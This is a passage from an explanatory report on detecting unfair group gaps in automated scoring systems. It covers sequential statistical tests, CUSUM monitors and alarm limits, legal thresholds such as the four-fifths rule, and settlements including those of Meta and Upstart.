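So smaller gaps do more damage before they can be proven. A university with 100 applicants a year from group B would need three years to establish the 10-point gap and 72 years to establish the 2-point gap. With only 20 such applicants a year, even the 10-point gap would take 15 years to establish.

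A result of "no significant difference" is therefore poor evidence of fairness to a small group. An operator that reports this result should also report the smallest gap the test was likely to detect, which is about 17 points with 100 pairs.

If the suspected fault lies in the software, the operator can get data faster by running stored files through it. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested such an audit on models that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The auditor submits one file at a time and compares how well two explanations fit the results so far, one in which the gap between men and women is above 5 points and one in which it is 5 points or less. The audit finds a violation if the first explanation fits 16 times as well as the second. It clears the model if the second fits nearly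 5 times as well as the first. If neither happens within 4,000 files, or before the files run out, the audit is inconclusive.

For two models with gaps of about 17 points in their rates of favourable results, the audit needed around 200 files on average and was right in all 20 runs. For two models with gaps of about 9 points, it needed around 2,400 files, and 25 to 30 per cent of runs were inconclusive. It did worse on equal opportunity, which counts only people who actually earned more than $50,000. With gaps of about 8 points, 70 to 80 per cent of runs were inconclusive.

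An audit that can clear a system is useful because the betting test can only find a system unfair or continue testing. But Pitsiorlas and colleagues require much less evidence to clear a model than to find a violation, and they don't claim exact error guarantees for either decision. The stored files used in an audit also have to resemble those of the people who apply, and they can't reveal unfairness by the staff who use the scores.

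### Many groups at once

Monitoring more groups, like testing more often, makes false alarms more likely. If an operator runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level on a fair system, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

Testing only broad groups can miss disparities between the smaller groups within them. Suppose a system approves 50 per cent of white men, 60 per cent of Black men, 60 per cent of white women and 50 per cent of Black women, and the four groups are equally large. Men and women have the same overall approval rate, as do Black and white people, but Black women are approved at a rate 10 percentage points lower than Black men. An employer that records two sexes, five ethnic groups and six age bands has 60 combinations of all three to test, or 125 groups if it includes the broader ones.

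The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. In the betting game, this multiplies the wealth limit by the same number. With 20 groups, the limit rises from 20 to 400, which doubles the wait in the example from 300 to 600 pairs. With 125 groups, the limit is 2,500 and the wait is about 780 pairs. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, consider the added delay modest compared with the effect of the gap's size. For intersections, finding 780 people is usually the bigger difficulty.

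Another option is to pool the evidence. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of combining the wealth from separate games, one for each group. Multiplying the wealth works best when most groups are affected, because many small gains compound. Averaging works better when only a few are affected, because the unaffected groups reduce the total less. In a simulation with 250 groups, the product reached its limit within about 50 steps when 75 per cent of the groups were affected, but had still not reached it after 1,000 steps when only a few were. Bharti and colleagues therefore split the stake equally between the two methods, which is nearly as fast as the better one in both situations.

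Multiplying the groups' results is safe only if they are independent, so it doesn't suit overlapping groups such as women and Black women. A pooled alarm may be enough to start an inquiry, but it doesn't identify the affected group, so an operator that wants to restrict the system for one group needs a separate result for that group.

### Counting individual alarms and complaints

Alarms about individuals, such as the three in the admissions case, can also together provide evidence about a group. Dai and colleagues developed a test of this kind for complaints. It checks whether a group's share of the complaints is more than, say, twice its share of everyone who dealt with the system.

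Suppose graduates of a certain type of university make up 10 per cent of applicants, and the sceptic bets that they account for more than 20 per cent of the monitor's alarms. With a bet of 1, she multiplies her wealth by 1.8 for each alarm about such a graduate and by 0.8 for every other alarm. If their true share of the alarms is 40 per cent, her wealth reaches 20 after about 30 alarms. Three alarms would not be enough, since even if all three were about these graduates, she would have only $1.8^3 \approx 5.8$.

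Complaints are harder to interpret than alarms because some groups complain more readily than others. Dai and colleagues show how to allow for this. If a group files at least 1.75 times its expected share of complaints, and its ratio of complaints to harm is at most 1.25 times the average, then its rate of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The 1.25 is an assumption that can't be checked from the complaints alone.

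They tested the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Their betting test covered 29 groups defined by age and sex. It would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, for having more than twice their expected share of the reports. But if two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test tends to flag the larger one first.

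Repeated complaints will not reveal systematic unfairness if they stay in separate files. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) finds that many reporting systems make no deliberate attempt to combine reports, and that these systems seem to have had little effect beyond individual cases.

### When the system or the applicants change

The discussion so far has assumed constant approval rates, but in practice they can change as providers update their software and the mix of applicants shifts. A long fair period can then delay the detection of a new fault. Suppose the sceptic always bets 0.2 and the system approves 60 per cent of both groups for the first 1,000 pairs. Her wealth typically falls to about 0.00006. If an update then lowers group B's rate to 50 per cent, she needs about 1,270 more pairs to reach 20, compared with 300 from a fresh start.

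Chugg and colleagues' adjustable bet is less affected because it stays small while there is no gap. They prove that a lasting gap takes as long to detect after a fair period as at the beginning, up to a constant factor. A gap that opens and closes again may go undetected.

For a planned update, the operator can start a new game with a stake of 1, so that evidence about the old version doesn't count against the new one. But each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With four versions a year and a limit of 20 for each, the yearly chance could be as high as 20 per cent. A limit of 80 for each version brings that maximum back to 5 per cent.

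When the time of the change is unknown, operators can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For each period, such as a week, the monitor measures the gap and updates a running total:

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + \text{gap}_t - \text{normal gap} - \text{allowance}\bigr)$$

A CUSUM keeps a running total of each week's gap minus the normal gap and a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The allowance absorbs small fluctuations, and the total can't fall below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay a later alarm. Suppose the normal gap is 2 points, the allowance 1 point and the limit 10 points. If the gap rises to 5 points, the total grows by 2 points a week and reaches the limit after about five weeks. A CUSUM can therefore catch small, steady gaps that a monitor judging each week separately may miss, which is why *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help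 and When They Harm* proposes one.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested one on synthetic patient records. They simulated 16 diseases in three populations each, 48 runs in all, and made the system less fair to patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The monitor checked the gap in error rates after every 1,200 patients. They tried three alarm limits, expressed as multiples of the normal variation in the gap:

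| Alarm limit | Changes detected | False alarms | Patients scored before a detected change set off an alarm (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 41 of 48 | 59 | about 1,800 |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 27 | 3,000 |
| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 11 | about 3,400 |

The last column makes strict limits look better than they are, because it leaves out changes the monitor missed altogether. The errors were also unevenly spread. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three populations, and 7 of the 8 missed changes came from another. A limit that a provider tunes on one hospital's patients may therefore work badly at another hospital. Roy and colleagues recommend no default limit and suggest that each operator set one using its own data.

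After an alarm of this kind, the operator still has to find out what changed. Keeping a fixed set of old files and scoring them again helps. If the new scores differ from the old ones, the software has changed. Otherwise, the cause is more likely a change in who applies or in how staff use the scores.

### One limit for an inquiry and another for stopping

A deployer can respond differently to weak and strong evidence by setting two alarm limits, a lower one that starts an inquiry and a higher one that stops use. The sceptic's wealth works well for this because each limit has a known bound on false alarms. If the system is fair, the wealth has at most a 20 per cent chance of ever reaching 5 and at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100.

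Where to put the limits depends on two costs. A low limit makes it more likely that the operator acts against a fair system, while a high one lets an unfair system harm more people first. Write $L$ for the limit, $F$ for the cost of acting against a fair system, $h$ for the harm an unfair system does per pair of decisions, $g$ for the growth per pair and $p$ for the probability, before any data, that the system is unfair. Using Ville's bound as the chance of a false alarm, the expected cost is roughly

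$$(1-p)\,\frac{F}{L} + p\,\frac{h \ln L}{g}$$

which is lowest at

$$L = \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{F g}{h}$$

The system with approval rates of 60 and 50 per cent wrongly rejects 0.1 people per pair, and $g$ is about 0.01. Suppose the deployer thinks that the system is as likely to be unfair as fair, that a needless inquiry is as bad as 50 wrongful rejections, and that needlessly stopping the system is as bad as 1,000.

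| | Start an inquiry | Stop use |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the system is fair | 50 wrongful rejections | 1,000 wrongful rejections |
| Wealth limit | 5 | 100 |
| Highest chance that a fair system ever reaches it | 20% | 1% |
| Pairs needed if the system is unfair | 160 | 460 |
| Wrongful rejections by then | 16 | 46 |

If the deployer had initially put the chance of unfairness at only one in five, both limits would be four times as high. If a wrongful rejection did twice as much harm, both would be half as high. The inputs are rough and open to dispute, especially the exchange rate between a needless stop and a wrongful rejection. But a deployer that picks a limit without doing the calculation is still using an exchange rate that nobody can see. The growth and the harm also depend on the size of the gap, so the deployer should calculate with the smallest gap it would be willing to stop for.

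The inquiry may find the fault long before the wealth reaches 100, as Unica could by re-scoring files, and the deployer then has no reason to wait for the higher limit. An inquiry that finds no fault is less conclusive. Roy and colleagues tested a diagnostic tool for telling whether a gap comes from the model or from errors in the recorded outcomes. It was correct in all 144 test cases when given the right input columns to examine, but when given the wrong ones, it missed the model's fault in all 48 runs, with nothing in its output to show the error. In 36 of those runs it reported no material gap.

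The sceptic's wealth also doesn't measure the size of a gap, since even a gap of 2 points will take it past 100 given enough decisions. To prevent a trivial gap from stopping the system, Chugg and colleagues subtract a tolerated gap $\varepsilon$ from each difference, making the payoff $1 + \lambda(a - b - \varepsilon)$. Because either group could be disadvantaged, the sceptic splits her stake between two games, one for each direction, which doubles the limit for each.

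System 2 from the admissions example selected 52 per cent of group A and 31 per cent of group B. If those rates persist, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with the ideal bet needs about 70 pairs to establish that there is a gap, and about 240 to establish that it exceeds 10 points. The interval that is reliable at all times needed about 3,300 decisions per group to reach the same conclusion. The university could start an inquiry once it has evidence of any gap, and stop using the system only once it has strong evidence of a gap above 10 points, provided that 10 points is the right threshold.

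## How large a difference counts: numerical thresholds in law and settlements

The 10-point limit in the admissions example was arbitrary. Regulators, courts and the parties to settlements have set their own limits, which apply to different measures. Crossing one rarely forces an operator to stop using a system. More often, the operator has to justify the difference or look for a version of the system that reduces it.

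### Four-fifths and two standard deviations

The best-known threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It uses the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable results divided by the rate of the most favoured group. The agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. They can still object to a smaller difference if it is both statistically and practically significant, and can disregard a larger one based on only a few people.

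An employer whose ratio is too low may keep its test if it can show with evidence that the test measures or predicts job performance. This is called validation, and it takes a lot of work. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion against the Guidelines, counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of validation study.

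In court, a low ratio helps with only the first of three steps. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, prohibits some practices that look neutral but harm one group more than others. Lawyers call this disparate impact. First, the person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the employer loses if it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well and cause less disparity.

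Courts often measure the disparity in standard deviations instead. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court considered grand jury selection in a Texas county where 79.1 per cent of the population was Mexican-American. Of the 870 people the county summoned over 11 years, 339 were Mexican-American, whereas random selection would have produced about 688. The standard deviation, a measure of how much such a count typically varies by chance, was about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court said in a footnote that a difference of more than "two or three" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. A threshold of two standard deviations roughly matches the 5 per cent convention from the previous section.

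*Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided the same year, shows how much the result depends on the comparison group. A school district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were Black. Counting the city's teachers, 15.4 per cent of teachers in the area were Black, and the district had fallen short by more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the figure was 5.7 per cent and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for a decision on which comparison was right.

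To compare two groups of applicants, an operator can use

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' approval rates, $p$ is the rate for everyone together, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants. The result $z$ is the gap in standard deviations.

### Two cases that split the tests

Suppose a large lender and a small employer each compare two groups:

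| | Lender | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 9,800 of 10,000 (98%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Approved in group B | 9,400 of 10,000 (94%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.96 (passes) | 0.67 (fails) |
| Gap in standard deviations | 14.4 (fails) | 0.9 (passes) |
| Refusals in groups A and B | 200 and 600 | 4 and 6 |

The lender comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, yet it refuses people in group B three times as often as people in group A, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The rule doesn't detect this because it compares approval rates, and the lender approves nearly everyone. A system that approves at least 80 per cent of every group will always pass, even if it accepts everyone in group A and refuses one in five people in group B.

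The employer fails the rule, but one more approval in group B would raise the ratio to 0.83. With groups this small, failing is very weak evidence of unfairness. If ten people from each group apply and a fair system gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of approval, the ratio still falls below 0.8 about 56 per cent of the time.

Counting standard deviations has the opposite weakness, because the same gap counts for more standard deviations as the number of decisions grows. With 100 applicants per group instead of 10,000, the lender's gap would be only 1.4 standard deviations. With 100,000 per group, approval rates of 50 and 49.5 per cent would be 2.2 standard deviations apart, but few people would stop a system over half a percentage point.

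The standard-deviation test is suitable for deciding whether chance could explain a gap, provided the operator tests only once. A monitor that keeps testing needs the sequential methods from the previous section. The four-fifths rule is a rough check on the size of a gap when the groups are large and favourable results are scarce, as in hiring. Where most people get the favourable result, the operator should compare refusals and count the extra ones. The lender, for example, has refused 400 more people in group B than it would have at group A's rate. The operator needs this count because a ratio of refusals can mislead too. Three refusals in 10,000 against one in 10,000 is also a threefold difference, but it amounts to only two extra refusals per 10,000 people.

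Both tests compare only the rates of favourable results, so both are versions of demographic parity. System 1 from the admissions example passes both because it selected half of each group, although it did no better than chance within group B. System 2 selected equally well in both groups but fails both tests, with an impact ratio of 0.60 and a gap of 3.0 standard deviations. Under the three-step approach, an employer with System 1 would probably never have to offer a defence, while an employer with System 2 would have a good one at the second step.

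### "Particular disadvantage" in Europe

EU law sets no fixed numerical threshold. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral-looking rule or practice is indirect discrimination if it would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at "a particular disadvantage", unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The UK's Equality Act 2010 contains a very similar test.

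European courts have taken seriously some gaps that would pass the four-fifths rule. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule requiring employees to have two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The legal test at the time was whether a "considerably smaller" share of women could comply. The European Court of Justice thought this gap did not look considerable, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. A majority of the House of Lords then found that the gap had persisted long enough, but the government won because it could justify the rule.

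In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants did not have to prove the reason for a gap. Black and minority ethnic civil servants had passed a promotion test at 40.3 per cent of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The ruling matters for automated systems because a monitor may establish a gap long before anyone finds its cause.

An operator in Europe therefore can't treat 0.8 as a safe level. The lender with approval rates of 98 and 94 per cent will probably have to justify its system.

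### Publication without a pass mark

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to hire or promote people must get an independent bias audit every year and publish the impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although someone suing under another law might use that figure as evidence.

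The law also applies only where the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* points out, so an employer can avoid it by giving managers the larger role.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the responsible city agency in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the agency had found one. The agency has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would lead to more published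 ratios, but someone else would still have to decide which ratios are too low.

### Meta's targets for housing advertisements

A settlement can set limits that the law does not specify. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that the algorithms that choose which Facebook users see housing advertisements relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Under the settlement terms on the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, stopped using one advertising tool for housing, and built a Variance Reduction System to even out who sees the advertisements.

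Under the targets agreed in January 2023, Meta compares the people eligible to see each advertisement with the people who saw it. If women made up 50 per cent of the eligible audience but received 42 per cent of the views, the variance for sex is 8 points. Meta has to keep the variance within 5 points for an agreed share of its housing advertisements, and within 10 points for a larger share.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the independent reviewer, gives these results for September to December 2023, for advertisements with at least 300 views:

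| Share of advertisements with | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex variance of at most 10 points | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Sex variance of at most 5 points | 78.3% | 83.8% |
| Race variance of at most 10 points | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Race variance of at most 5 points | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta met every target, but the targets are loose enough that almost one advertisement in five could miss the 10-point limit for race without a breach. Meta also estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and Guidehouse found in tests on synthetic data that the results were sensitive to how certain an estimate had to be before Meta used it. A fault in Meta's sampling made some comparison samples too small, but Guidehouse calculated that the possible error was smaller than the margin by which Meta had passed.

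Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) criticise the settlement's measure in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The settlement counts views, so showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women can help meet the target. Meta can also reduce a disparity by showing an advertisement to fewer people overall. In their experiments, the new system reduced variance but raised advertisers' cost per person reached.

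The Justice Department lists five verification reports up to October 2024, the last with an update that December. It says the settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended oversight, Meta no longer has to meet the targets.

### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Upstart, an American company whose software assesses borrowers for lenders, agreed in December 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. Two advocacy groups had raised concerns about its use of data on borrowers' education. Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the firm would check whether the model disadvantaged any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory model would predict as well.

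Relman Colfax, the monitor of Upstart's lending model, set the limit for the impact ratio at 0.90. If a lender approves 50 per cent of group A, group B's approval rate crosses this limit when it falls below 45 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under the four-fifths rule. Crossing the limit triggers a search for alternatives if the gap is also statistically significant. The monitor found such a gap for Black applicants. The final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), stresses that this does not by itself prove a violation. Relman Colfax had noted earlier that the comparison did not account for creditworthiness.

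An alternative model could not create a significant new disparity for another group, significantly worsen an existing one, or predict risk much less accurately for some groups. It also had to perform about as well as the existing model, and the two sides never agreed on this point.

Suppose the existing model scores 80 on some measure of accuracy, with a margin of error from 79 to 81, and a fairer model scores 79.5. The monitor would adopt the fairer model because 79.5 is within the existing model's margin of error. Upstart compares the two models directly. If both assess the same borrowers, chance variation in the sample affects them alike, so the margin of error on the 0.5-point difference might be only 0.2. Upstart would therefore conclude that the fairer model is less accurate and reject it.

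Upstart has the better method for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another, but as the monitor argued, a real difference can still be too small to matter. The monitor's solution relies on a margin of error, which is an odd measure of how much accuracy a business can give up. If the margin mainly reflects a shortage of test data, collecting more data will narrow it and rule out alternatives that were acceptable before. It would be clearer to agree on a tolerable loss before the search for alternatives begins. Relman Colfax describes lenders that do something like this. If they would not rebuild a model over a 5 per cent drop in performance, they also accept a fairer model that performs up to 5 per cent worse.

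Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 limit, though it reserves its newest search technique mainly for ratios below 0.80. The monitor had found an alternative model that would probably have been viable, but never recommended it because Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax warns that if an alternative has to match the old model exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one.

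### When reacting to a gap is itself unlawful

An employer can also break the law by responding to a disparity. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, along with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios were 0.54 and 0.34, far below four-fifths. By the formula above, the gap between white and Black candidates was 1.9 standard deviations, so here too the tests give different results. The city threw out the exam results because it feared a lawsuit over disparate impact, and firefighters who had passed then sued.

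In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of race was itself discrimination, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratios were not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparity, and it had no strong evidence of either. For an American employer, an alarm about a group gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but a poor reason to cancel results that people already have.

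*Ricci*'s implications are less clear for an employer that leaves past results alone and changes its system for future applicants. The Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to people of all races. In a 2017 exchange about algorithms, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues took *Ricci* as a reason to build fairness in from the start, because later corrections might be unlawful. The legal scholar Pauline Kim replied that the decision protects people who have relied on a completed test, and that nobody has a comparable claim to the continued use of a scoring model. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), distinguishing a general overhaul of promotion requirements from a race-based adjustment of particular results.

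The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view. It considers even a neutral-looking change intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance, which would cover many changes for future use. This view is hard to reconcile with the rest of its opinion, under which refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparity can be evidence of discrimination. An employer that learns of such an alternative could be accused of discrimination either for refusing it or for adopting it because of its effect on the racial balance.

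Courts don't have to follow the opinion, and Kim's reading fits the facts of *Ricci* better, since the firefighters had studied for a particular exam and passed it. Still, some changes are easier to defend than others. Fixing software that mishears applicants when the sound is poor, for example, corrects an error for everyone. Before its monitorship began, Upstart made a change that is harder to defend. It identified colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belonged to one racial group, and adjusted their graduates' income figures so that these colleges matched the others on average. Title VII prohibits going further and giving racial groups different cut-off scores.

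### US enforcement after 2025 and 2026

Federal agencies declared in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (April 2024) that existing discrimination law applied to automated systems. Much of the federal government has since stopped enforcing the part of that law on disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the change to an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

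**Employment.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has decided not to enforce Title VII's rule on disparate impact, a decision the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott criticised in a letter to its chair. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's reading of the rule unconstitutional. The Office argued that ordinary selection methods such as aptitude tests should be presumed job-related, and that a disparity should lead to liability only where it points to likely intentional discrimination. It also argued that an alternative method would have to be equally effective, including in cost, and that a reasonable dispute about this should favour the employer. Upstart takes a similar position on alternative models.

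The EEOC then withdrew its guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July, and employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, have lasted longer. The federal personnel office removed them from its rules on 31 July, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports. The EEOC's published timetable, described in the National Law Review, projected that a final rule rescinding them would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule would still be in effect in December 2026. The EEOC says that its rescission would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines.

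Gaps may also become harder to measure. *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026) describes a July proposal to end the workforce reports that large employers have filed for decades and the related recordkeeping duties.

**Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules, effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the Act. The change matters most for loans not secured by a home, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). These include personal loans like those Upstart's model assesses. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact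 claims under the Fair Housing Act.

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*), and an agency can't undo that ruling. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its own disparate impact rules. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) still described this as a proposal in late April. If HUD deletes the rules, courts will decide disparate impact cases without its framework.

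In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) lists this as a final rule.

These agencies cannot repeal a statute, so disparate impact liability remains in Title VII, where Congress put it in 1991, and workers can still bring their own suits. State laws, including New Jersey's, also continue to apply. An American employer whose monitor finds an impact ratio of 0.6 is now unlikely to hear from the EEOC, but a rejected applicant could still sue.

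## Weighing severity and pattern against the cost of stopping

None of these thresholds depends on what the decision is about. A gym discount and a mortgage can have the same impact ratio of 0.6, but being refused a mortgage harms people far more. The operator therefore also has to judge how serious the violations are and how stopping the system would affect people.

### What makes violations grave

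Wrongly refusing someone a benefit can make them lose their home, which is far more serious than wrongly refusing them a discount worth a few pounds. Whether the operator can undo the harm may matter as much as its size. If the university discovers in May that it wrongly rejected Alexa, it can still admit her for the autumn. Two years later, she has probably gone elsewhere, and the university can't restore the time she lost.

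The number of people affected matters both as a count and as a share. Forty wrongful rejections among 4,096 applicants is about 1 per cent, but if all forty were among the 45 applicants from one university, the system has nearly closed the programme to applicants from there. Automation can also increase the number affected, because a prejudiced admissions officer affects only the files he handles, while a faulty score affects every file it is used for. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that harms from AI may occur "at a huge scale and very quickly".

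Violations concentrated in one group or one use of the system are worse for the people affected but often easier to contain with a restriction. Violations scattered across all kinds of applicants look less like discrimination, but the operator may not be able to safely keep any part of the system running.

The direction of the error matters too. Overrating John did him no harm, though such an error can take a place from somebody else, as Eugene's score could. Where everyone who qualifies gets a benefit, overrating someone costs the operator money but takes nothing from other applicants. Sometimes it is unclear whether a high score helps or harms, because a child-protection investigation intrudes on a family that has done nothing wrong but rescues a child in danger.

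Finally, any set of violations is more worrying when its cause is unknown. If Unica knows that a wrong entry in the ranking table lowered Alexa's score, she can look for other people the same entry affected. Without knowing the cause, she can't tell whether the fault affected anyone beyond the cases the monitor found.

These factors affect how much evidence an operator should wait for, though they don't add up to a single score. In the earlier formula for alarm limits, doubling the harm from each wrongful refusal halved the limit for stopping.

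### When one case is enough

Peter James and his wife, both 61, went to a public swimming pool in Eastleigh, England. The council gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so she paid nothing and he paid 75p. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords ruled by 3–2 that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners.

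By most of the factors above, the case was trivial. The harm was 75p and the council could have refunded it. But it revealed a rule that treated every man of that age worse than a woman of the same age, so nobody needed to collect further cases. Outside narrow exceptions, UK and EU law do not let an organisation justify direct discrimination by race or sex, however good its purpose. (Age is different, since both allow some justifications for using it directly.)

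Software can also contain such rules. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a company that hires online tutors, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The agency said the rule had rejected more than 200 people, but two applications were enough to expose it. An applicant had reportedly sent in the same application with two different birth dates and got an interview only with the more recent date. The company denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023.

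Unica's monitor makes the same kind of comparison. If the two files differ only in a protected characteristic, nobody has to argue about how large a difference in scores is acceptable. Alexa's case is weaker evidence because the system read her university, not her race. Unica has therefore found a possible case of indirect discrimination and needs to check other applicants. If changing the entry for race left the score the same, that would not show the system is fair, because other entries can stand in for race.

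One case can also be enough to pause a system if a second would be intolerable, for example if a faulty score has led to a child's wrongful removal from home. A serious possibility that the same thing will happen again before anyone finds the cause justifies the pause, even if the operator doesn't believe the system is systematically unfair.

### What risk matrices leave out

Product-safety regulators routinely weigh rare, grave harms against common, mild ones. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines for Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, sort injuries into four levels. An assessor works out how a product could hurt someone, estimates the chance of this over the product's lifetime, and reads the risk from a table. In shortened form, it looks like this:

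| Chance of injury | Level 1: first aid | Level 2: possible emergency visit | Level 3: hospital stay | Level 4: death or serious disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
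| Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

An operator could replace the injuries with harms such as a delay, a lost opportunity, lost income and a lost home. This would at least keep the operator from treating a thousand short delays as worse than one eviction just because there are more of them. But the method is misleading for discrimination in several ways.

An average across all applicants can hide a serious risk to a small group. Suppose a fault causes level 2 harm to half of a group that makes up one in a thousand applicants. The chance of harm is 1 in 2,000 across all applicants, which is a medium risk, but 1 in 2 within the group, which is a serious one. Under the guidelines, assessors should consider vulnerable consumers separately, and an operator should likewise rate the risk to each group separately.

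Even then, the matrix doesn't show inequality between groups. If a system wrongly refuses 3 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another, and the harm is at level 2, both groups fall in the same cell. They would also share a cell if the rates were 2 and 40 per cent. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that matrices can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

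A faulty score can harm the same person repeatedly. If five lenders each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing an applicant, and their errors are independent, all five will wrongly refuse her about once in three million times. If they all use the same software and the fault concerns something in her file, all five will refuse her.

A matrix would also rate James's 75p as low risk, whatever rule caused it. The AI Act avoids this mistake, since its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental-rights law as well as injuries and deaths.

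### The proportionality test, in both directions

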